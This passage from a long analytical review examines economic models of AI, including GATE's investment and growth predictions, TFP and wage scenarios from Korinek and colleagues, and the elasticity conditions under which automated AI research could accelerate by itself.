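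On price lists, the largest models usually cost the most per token, which seems to contradict this. Both can be true if the better model needs far fewer tokens, or if its developer distils it into a smaller one. But GATE's equation does not show which of these happens, or why the saving should follow a square.

The first row of the table is believable because estimates for current models range from about 1 to 15 workers per H100 equivalent. The last row, which comes from drawing a line between a character reader and a human brain, is far beyond anything researchers have measured. It implies that work AI has already mastered would cost almost nothing.

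### Why growth can speed up before AI does everything

GATE combines the work done on all tasks, by people and AI, into one quantity called effective labour:

*effective labour = (average over all tasks of work^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

*output = constant × effective labour^0.65 × capital^0.35*

The exponent ρ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE allows only negative values, which make tasks complement each other. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still needs nurses, so the number of nurses limits how many patients it can treat. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As some kinds of work become cheap, the work that remains expensive takes up a growing share of spending and holds back output.

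Suppose AI does an unlimited amount of every task it has automated. Effective labour still has a ceiling, because people have to do the rest. From GATE's equation, the ceiling is:

*effective labour ÷ its level without AI = (1 − share automated)^(1/ρ − 1)*

This assumes that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks. If they cannot move at all, the exponent is 1/ρ instead. The table gives the ceilings for the default ρ of −0.65 and for a ρ of −5, the strongest bottleneck that GATE allows.

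| Tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers cannot move | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 350 | 35 | 16 | 1.6 |

The first column of ceilings shows why growth can accelerate long before full automation. Automating some tasks frees people to do the others, so the remaining tasks limit output less as AI advances. Even with no new capital, raising the share of automated tasks from 30% to 40% lifts the ceiling on output by 29%, and going from 70% to 80% nearly doubles it. At GATE's default settings, a ten-point increase in automation takes only about 4.6 times as much effective training compute, so one such increase a year would be enough for very rapid growth.

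Potlogea and Ho report similar results from the full simulations, where growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive growth", when AI has automated 50% to 70%. They conclude that critics overrate Baumol effects, because growth usually accelerated sharply even with much tighter bottlenecks.

That conclusion depends on more than ρ. In the last column of the table, automating 90% of tasks raises effective labour by at most 60%. Real workers are somewhere between the two extremes, since a displaced translator can retrain but needs time to do it. The default ρ is also uncertain, because Epoch AI derived it from estimates of substitution across the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to how individual tasks combine.

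A constant ρ may be wrong too. AI that drafts routine letters makes an experienced lawyer more productive, but a later model might take over the lawyer's part as well, changing AI from a complement to a substitute. *GATE* acknowledges that these relationships are likely to change. Its model also has a fixed list of tasks, so people never gain new kinds of work, and it leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical tasks. New tasks could keep people employed for longer, and a shortage of robots could create a lasting bottleneck in work such as construction and nursing.

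GATE leaves out all improvements in technology outside AI. If AI also helped scientists find better medicines and materials, output would grow faster than the model predicts.

### A planner who can see the future

Higher output gives the planner more to invest, which completes the loop. The planner chooses how much to invest in each year to maximise the well-being of an average household over its whole future:

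*well-being = sum over time of discounted (consumption per person^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)*

The discount rate is 5% a year, before an adjustment for population growth. The constant η is 1.45, so an extra dollar is worth less to a richer household. Together, these numbers limit how much the planner invests, because people who expect to be rich soon prefer to spend more now. An investment has to return about 9% a year (5% + 1.45 × 3%) to be worthwhile if consumption per person grows 3% a year, and 34% if consumption per person grows 20%.

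The planner still invests enormous amounts because full automation is so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of their work, so it can make sense to spend trillions of dollars now to get there a little sooner. By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task needs and that AI will eventually do every task.

GATE's equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so a computer starts with a guess for every year's decisions and improves it step by step. The calculation covers 160 years to produce an 80-year forecast. Epoch AI warns that this method can fail for some inputs, so a strange result may be a calculation error rather than a prediction about AI.

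A single planner also represents competing companies poorly. In theory, a competitive market would make the same choices as the planner if companies received all the benefits of their investments and paid all the costs. But competitors can copy a company's research, which reduces that company's incentive to invest, and a race to dominate the market can lead companies to spend too much. The planner also ignores harms such as accidents and misuse, which companies may not pay for either.

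GATE does not model separate companies, so it has no market prices, wages or interest rates. This makes it harder to test, because forecasters cannot compare its predictions with what investors currently expect.

### What the model predicts

Epoch AI's overview, *GATE*, reports that the world economy grows by roughly 6% to 60% a year while AI automates work, which is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In the default simulation that Potlogea and Ho describe, AI investment is $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output, and economic growth reaches 23% in 2027.

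Potlogea and Ho consider that growth rate extremely unlikely. They therefore ran the model again with three optional restraints:

- The planner acts as if research spending were only a tenth of its true amount. This represents companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research.
- The planner gives a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers cannot move from automated tasks to other ones.

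With all three restraints, the economy still grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

The first two restraints have limited effects. Because λ is 0.14, dividing research spending by ten slows efficiency improvements by only 28%. Potlogea and Ho found that this restraint alone barely changed investment in the first year. Adding the planner's uncertainty reduced first-year investment from 24% of output to about 15%. But that uncertainty disappears once AI has automated more than 30% of tasks, because the planner then knows that full automation is possible.

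Another reason to doubt the explosive growth in the restrained simulation is that it occurs around full automation. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE is likely to make poor predictions close to that point and afterwards. In the model, training is valuable mainly because it adds to the tasks AI can do, so the planner stops training once AI can do them all. In reality, better AI might do useful things that no person can do. The 12% figure is better supported, although it still depends on very cheap digital workers.

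Critics disagree about whether GATE's forecasts are too aggressive or too cautious. Many economists expect much slower growth, whereas Greenblatt found that even the 95th-percentile scenario on GATE's website was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. Potlogea and Ho reasonably argue that extreme confidence in either direction is hard to justify. But criticism from both sides does not show that GATE's numbers are about right, because the model could greatly overestimate investment and still underestimate how quickly AI speeds up research.

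### What has happened since

Actual investment has been far below the model's early predictions. Even in late 2026, companies were spending just under $1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output. The model's planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, at least 25 times as much. If companies' spending kept growing 70% a year, it would take about six years to reach that level.

There is also little sign of the growth that GATE predicted for 2027. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that AI's economic effects remain muted, even though models have matched experts on a benchmark of professional tasks.

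Potlogea and Ho take the shortfall in investment as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI. They also suggest other explanations, including future regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors who can see that the model is wrong in important ways.

The shortfall is probably stronger evidence against the model than against investors. The world saves only about 27% of its output, so $25 trillion would take nearly all the savings that now fund every kind of investment, including houses, roads and factories. GATE's error more likely comes from its planner than from over-optimism about technology. Unlike investors, the planner is certain that full automation will come and can redirect a quarter of the world's output towards it in the first year. Over-optimism about technology is an unlikely explanation because GATE's starting rates of progress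 in hardware and software were slower than recent measurements, and its cost of adding chips was higher than companies have paid.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by replacing the planner's early choices with actual spending and keeping the equations for technology and production. But investment then becomes an assumption again, as in Davidson's model, so the forecast no longer explains why investment rises or falls.

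## What do economic models predict when AI's progress is taken as given?

Many economists avoid GATE's problem with investment by not forecasting AI's progress. They assume a path for what AI can do and how widely people use it, then calculate the effects on output, wages and jobs. A richer economy cannot speed up AI in these models, but researchers can measure most of the inputs.

### One formula, two very different answers

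The simplest version estimates total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT published one forecast, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another. Both used this formula:

*TFP gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the value*

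If a task takes up 1% of all spending and becomes 27% cheaper, the economy frees 0.27% of its resources for other uses. Economists call the general result Hulten's theorem. It is accurate only for small changes, because a large fall in cost also changes how much of each task people buy.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, compares the inputs:

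| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed work worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

In a $31 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy, these gains are worth about $200 billion and $2.1 trillion a year by the end of the decade. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but each difference makes the second gain larger, and together they multiply to a factor of about ten.

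Acemoglu's 23% is the most clearly outdated input. It is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for custom-built computer vision systems, but firms can now rent general-purpose models instead.

More recently, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that AI already affected 14% of the economy's work in mid-2026, weighting each task by what workers earn from it. That makes 20% after ten years look low, especially as their estimate counts some kinds of use at only half weight. The 27% cost saving has held up better, since they assume savings of 26% to 36% in mid-2026.

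People were using AI for only about a tenth of the work it affected. Putting these numbers into the formula, with a labour share of 60%, gives a TFP gain of 0.2% to 0.3% so far. That is too small to stand out in national statistics, but it is a third to almost half of what Acemoglu expected over a decade.

### From productivity to wages and jobs

The formula does not show who receives the gain or who loses work. Korinek and colleagues built a larger model of the US economy to answer those questions for the years up to 2030.

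Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, identifies Anton Korinek and his co-author Peter McCrory as economists at Anthropic, an AI developer. The Anthropic Institute, which an Anthropic co-founder leads, published the paper. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, and according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the company does not say which is most likely.

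The model divides each task, such as reviewing contracts, into instances, such as a single review. AI can automate an instance by doing all of it, or augment it by helping a worker do it faster. In the model, both reduce the cost by the same amount, so the TFP gain is the same either way, but the effect on pay is very different. Suppose a clerk costs $10 to process an insurance claim and AI can do it for $9. Automating the claim saves the economy $1, but workers lose $10 of income, $9 of which goes to whoever owns the AI. Economists call automation that saves this little "so-so automation".

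Workers can still gain overall, because cheaper production raises the value of the work that people continue to do. To a first approximation, wages and the price of renting capital share the whole gain:

*0.6 × percentage change in wages + 0.4 × percentage change in the rental price of capital ≈ percentage TFP gain*

In the middle scenario, TFP rises about 3% and wages rise 1.9%, before the model accounts for unemployment. Wages would rise 5.5% if the rental price of capital stayed the same, but it rises 4.6% because AI increases the demand for computers and other capital faster than companies can supply them.

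Korinek and colleagues then divide workers into two groups. The first group works in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales, teaching and programming, and makes up 62% of workers. The second group works in all other occupations, such as building, cooking and driving. In the model, AI directly affects only the first group, although demand for the second group's work grows as the economy gets richer. The division is crude, since the cognitive group also includes nurses, who do a lot of physical work.

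Workers who lose cognitive jobs have trouble moving to the other group. In US survey data from 2010 to 2019, 19% of cognitive workers who found a job after unemployment had changed group, compared with 11% of workers from the other group. From this, Korinek and colleagues calculate that searching outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as searching within it. They lower this to 8% and 4% in the two more disruptive scenarios. Managers and professionals change groups less often than sales and office staff, and many displaced workers would compete for the same openings.

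AI also speeds up research in the model, but only slightly. Each year, research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so if AI makes GDP 5% larger, research gets 5% more money. This raises annual TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger in 2030 than without AI.

### Assumptions behind the scenarios

The scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates of how much work AI affects and how much AI is used. The first estimate comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and the second draws on a Census Bureau survey of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

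| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that automates rather than augments | 50–75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | not measured | 50 | 25 | 0 |

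The 50% to 75% range for automation also comes from data on Claude's use. About half of conversations in its chat product look like automation, compared with three quarters of use by companies that build Claude into their own software. Past research found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but over the next 30 years they numbered only about half as many as the tasks automation removed. The extreme scenario departs from this history by assuming no new tasks.

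Over three and a half years, the amount of work done with AI grows about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. The scenarios therefore differ mostly in how fast people adopt AI and how far its abilities spread.

### Three economies in 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
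| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

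Acemoglu's 0.66% is a gain in TFP alone, so it is not comparable with these GDP figures. The substantial scenario raises TFP by only 3.1%. The rest of its 8.3% GDP gain comes mostly from a capital stock 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Since capital earns 40% of income, the larger stock adds roughly 5.5 percentage points to GDP.

The substantial scenario is less optimistic about TFP than Aghion and Bunel, whose forecast averages 0.68 percentage points a year. The scenario averages 0.51, by the MIT Stone Center's calculation, and much of that gain comes late. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027, so economic data from 2026 can't rule any of them out.

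In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger. The whole gain goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, and total pay in other occupations is higher by nearly the same dollar amount. The gain in GDP is almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so it could cover their losses. Compensating them would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare.

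Korinek and colleagues found a less favourable ratio when they combined the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's levels of automation and disruption, and assumed scarce capital. GDP rose by 7.2%, but protecting cognitive workers' income would have taken 84% of the gain.

### How much capital can the economy add?

The supply of capital matters so much because it determines whether the average worker gains or loses. The baseline assumes that the capital stock grows 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. Korinek and colleagues reran the model with other values:

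| Growth in capital per 1% rise in rental price | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (baseline) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than 3%. They chose 3% because much of the new capital would be compute, which companies finance worldwide and can build in a year or two.

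A rough calculation suggests that the baseline is generous for the extreme scenario. Brown charts US GDP without AI at about $33.6 trillion in 2030, and the model assumes capital worth 3.5 times GDP, or about $117 trillion. The extreme scenario needs 56% more capital, an extra $66 trillion, which would mean adding about $19 trillion a year between mid-2026 and 2030. The substantial scenario needs an extra $16 trillion in total, and the modest one $2.7 trillion.

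If annual spending on AI chips and data centres keeps growing 70% a year from just under $1 trillion, it will total about $9.5 trillion from 2027 through 2029, which is between the amounts in the modest and substantial scenarios. This comparison is loose, because the model's capital includes ordinary buildings and machines, and a dollar buys more computing every year. But spending falls too far short of the extreme scenario for these differences to close the gap easily. If AI's abilities advanced that fast, capital would probably be scarcer than the baseline assumes, and the average wage could fall.

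### Lower pay or lost jobs

Wages in the model adjust slowly. When demand for cognitive workers falls, their wage moves half of the way each year toward the level that would keep them all employed, and firms lay off the workers they no longer want at the current wage.

Nobody knows how fast wages would adjust. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, but displaced workers often accept 10% to 20% less in a new job. In the extreme scenario, with fully flexible wages, pay for cognitive work falls 42% below its path without AI, and unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6%. If wages close just a tenth of the gap to their fully flexible level each year, pay for cognitive work ends up 2.8% higher, but unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24%.

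A forecast of 18% unemployment among cognitive workers therefore depends partly on how their pay changes. Unemployment could stay low even if AI harmed these workers by lowering their pay.

### What US adults expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation. Some respondents answered about 2027, but the model used only the answers about 2030.

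The median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it could do, and displaced workers to take about eight months to find a new job. Opinions varied widely. For example, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40% said it never would.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6% above its path without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. Respondents did not predict those outcomes, and the inputs the survey did not cover came from the substantial scenario.

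The wording of the question about AI's abilities also made a large difference. Six of the eight tasks translate to AI being able to do 71% of cognitive work. When cognitive workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27% of their hours. Using that figure would reduce the share of all work that AI affects from 44% to about 17%, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable their own work is, but they know much more about it than about writing contracts or running an online shop. The survey is weak evidence that the public expects substantial change.

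### Does AI have to cross a threshold first?

In these scenarios, AI's effects grow smoothly as people use it for more tasks. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that the economy could instead change suddenly once AI agents become good enough at working together. Imas directs research on the economics of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, so this argument also comes from inside an AI developer.

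The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms stop growing when organising more work internally costs more than buying it from others. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes AI agents' competence, which is their skill at particular tasks such as coding, from their coordination, which is their ability to cooperate. In its formal model, more competent agents raise a firm's output by a similar proportion whatever the firm's size, while better coordination lets the firm keep growing without becoming inefficient.

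A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the second effect can be abrupt. Suppose each agent costs a firm $1 and *n* agents together earn 10 × *n*^θ dollars, where θ measures how well they coordinate. The most profitable number of agents is then (10θ)^(1/(1 − θ)). If θ is 0.5, that is 25 agents, and doubling what they produce raises it to 100. If θ rises to 0.8 instead, with each agent no more productive individually, the number is about 33,000, and at 0.9 it is about 3.5 billion. The example ignores that prices would fall long before any firm reached that size.

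*Organizing Intelligence* predicts a sudden jump to one giant AI firm once the coordination threshold is crossed. If coordination keeps improving, firms then gradually shrink, because fewer agents can produce everything customers want to buy. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure, and notes that most benchmarks do not yet measure coordination.

The threshold argument and low use explain equally well why the economy has changed little even though AI's abilities have grown so quickly. If people use AI for only 1.4% of work, its effect on the economy should be small whether or not a threshold exists.

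Falling wages would not be decisive evidence either, because Korinek and colleagues' model also produces lower pay for cognitive work with little unemployment if wages are flexible. Better evidence would be large teams of agents doing much more per agent than small teams, followed by rapid growth in the firms that run them. Until someone measures the threshold, forecasters can use this argument to prepare for a sudden change but not to predict when it will happen.

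### What the models lose without the loop

Choosing AI's path in advance makes a forecast easier to check. If people are using AI for 5% of work in 2028, anyone can see that the modest scenario is already too low without solving a model of investment. An error in one input also cannot grow through a feedback loop, as GATE's investment error could.

The disadvantage is that the chosen path of AI progress may be inconsistent with the economy it produces. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's progress does not slow if companies cannot raise the extra $66 trillion. The model also cannot be used to estimate how a chip shortage or a tax on AI would change that progress, because it is an input.

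Like GATE, the model leaves out the fall in demand when workers lose income. Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Cambridge, argues more broadly in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that economists concentrate on how much AI will raise productivity and rarely ask what people will want the extra output for. This is a serious problem for the extreme scenario, which needs buyers for a third more output within a few years while 12% of workers are unemployed.

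Omitting the feedback from GDP growth to AI probably matters little in the modest and substantial scenarios. If AI spending stayed at the same share of GDP, an economy 8.3% larger would spend 8.3% more on AI, which is small compared with recent growth of 70% a year. Omitting AI's ability to speed up its own development matters more, because AI companies can benefit from it long before GDP changes.

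Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is likely a lower bound for this reason. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public web page on the scenarios, describes the extreme one as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". The model has no equation for that process. The assumed rise in AI's abilities and cost savings already includes any self-improvement. A forecaster who starts from the extreme scenario and then adds faster AI research would therefore count the same acceleration twice.

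## When do the feedback loops sustain themselves?

AI already helps people build better AI, but a feedback loop does not have to speed up. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, yet the industry has needed more and more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate. A stronger loop could produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs such as human labour and chips stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues derive a test for this from the elasticities along each loop.

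### Algorithms without AI's help

Suppose at first that only people do AI research. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700, so by that measure efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year.

An improvement can make the next one easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, by using up an easy idea. One elasticity, *e*, covers both effects. If the number of researchers stays fixed:

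*improvement per year = constant × efficiency^e*

*growth rate of efficiency = improvement per year ÷ efficiency = constant × efficiency^(e − 1)*

Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24% if *e* is 0.6 and raises it by 15% if *e* is 1.2, so growth accelerates by itself only when *e* is above one. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors find values well below one. Studies of software and AI algorithms do too, if they leave out other loops. When *e* is below one, progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

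### Adding AI to the research

AI creates a second loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% increase in capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.3%. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

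Loops that start and end at the same place add up, so the test becomes:

*e + (capability's response to algorithms × discovery's response to capability) > 1*

With *e* at 0.6, the total is 0.84. Progress still slows, but each doubling of efficiency now cuts the growth rate by only 10%. AI can therefore make progress faster than it would otherwise have been, even if progress doesn't accelerate.

Subtracting *e* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *e* gives an equivalent test, in which the ratio of AI's contribution to the drag it has to overcome must be greater than one. In this example the ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6, so the AI loop does not sustain itself.

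### Adding revenue, chips and data

More capable models also bring in revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. GATE models a similar loop using the output of the whole world economy, but one company's revenue is enough to start the loop. Some of the money pays for larger training runs and more data, which raise capability directly. The rest speeds up research by paying for experiments and for running AI systems that do research.

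The test now has three parts, and acceleration requires their sum to exceed one. The values below for each part are invented, and they assume that a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.2% and that 1% more revenue lets the company add 1% more of each input.

| Part | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms | 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Revenue pays for training and data, which raise capability | 0.2 × 1.0 | 0.2 |
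| Revenue pays for research compute, which improves algorithms | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

The 1.0 measures how strongly capability responds to training compute and data together, and the 0.75 measures how strongly discovery responds to research compute. None of the three parts reaches one, alone or paired with another, but all three together exceed it. A forecaster who tested each loop separately would wrongly conclude that progress could not accelerate.

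The total does not show how soon acceleration would begin. A company can use a better algorithm within weeks, but a large data centre takes about two years to build, so the parts that depend on money probably take effect later.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to a network in which research in one sector helps research in others. Suppose a 1% advance in either software or hardware speeds up research in its own sector by 0.8% and in the other by 0.3%. If both sectors advance by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so the two accelerate together, although neither could alone. In less symmetrical networks, the equivalent of this 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities, which must also exceed one.

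In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, plus 5% of research in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite. This is best read as a sign of very fast growth before the model stops applying.

The economic loops are hard to measure. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The loop through the wider economy is therefore probably still weak. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, but investors supply most of their budgets, and nobody has good estimates of how much more money a given gain in capability brings in.

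### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues put real numbers only into the AI research loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort, and write the test as:

*return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1*

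The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips grew 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also grew threefold, which gives a return of one.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling training compute has typically added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. One more point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency and, with a return of one, about 15% more research effort. Progress accelerates only if each point raises research productivity by at least that much, enough to offset the extra effort needed for the next point. Claude Opus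 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain covers a longer period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. In the 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, surveyed Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a 9% gain. These figures give the AI loop a strength of about 0.56. A strength of one would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same period.

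The estimate of 9% a point is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making an engineer four times faster does not make research four times faster if experiments still take as long. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point. The Anthropic survey also covered a different model from the one the 16 points come from.

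However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the effect of each point. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be over 17% a point, and the company would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

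The 15% is no firmer. The table recalculates it with other published estimates of algorithmic progress, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold. (The percentages are log changes, so they slightly understate the larger numbers.)

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
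| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, a 9% gain would be enough for acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and effort may well be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

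Spending offers another way to check the result. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, AI's influence on research depends on how much of the budget is spent on running AI. Estimates from 2023 imply that a one-point gain in capability is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. For one point to raise research effort by 15%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI at the 30% estimate, and even the whole budget would fall just short at the 15% estimate. OpenAI's share must have started below 1% to rise 100-fold, but the company has not published the current figure.

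The calibration is therefore weak evidence that AI research was still below the threshold in mid-2026, and it gives little indication of how long that will last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that recent gains fall short but are probably getting close. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

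### Why other models give different answers

Much of the disagreement arises because papers consider different stages of automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mainly considers what would happen once AI did all AI research. A 1% gain in efficiency would then let the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, so the loop's strength would equal the return to research. The central estimates it uses for that return range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

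This is compatible with a loop strength of 0.56 today, when people still do most of the research. But the optimistic result needs a return clearly above one. Cunningham and colleagues use a return that would leave a fully automated loop exactly at the threshold, and an estimate from computer chess is only 0.83.

Tadepalli's model does not assume full automation. In it, AI improves in capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, meaning how much work each chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

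A score above one means that improvement is fast enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Tadepalli's baseline scores are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likely bottleneck. Both scores exceeded one in 49% of simulations with varied inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

The capability score depends on a bold extrapolation. Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate the mix of work in AI research, and calculates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates 60% of the work that still needs people. If the remaining research work is mostly less clearly defined than METR's tasks, a longer time horizon would automate much less of it, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

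### Human judgement, experiments and data

People still choose many of the questions, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to try next. In Tadepalli's model, such tasks put the same kind of ceiling on research as they put on output in GATE:

*maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ share of tasks only people can do)^2.6*

If people have to do half the tasks, even unlimited AI can make research only about six times faster. That figure depends on GATE's default for how easily one task can replace another, which nobody has measured for AI research.

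AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing a research programme, and a bad choice of programme can waste months of automated work.

Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Adding a million AI researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips.

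Whether the feedback loops sustain themselves depends most on how large the experiments need to be. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one, a fixed stock of chips can support a lot of progress. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, limited data suggest that software progress alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models, but attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

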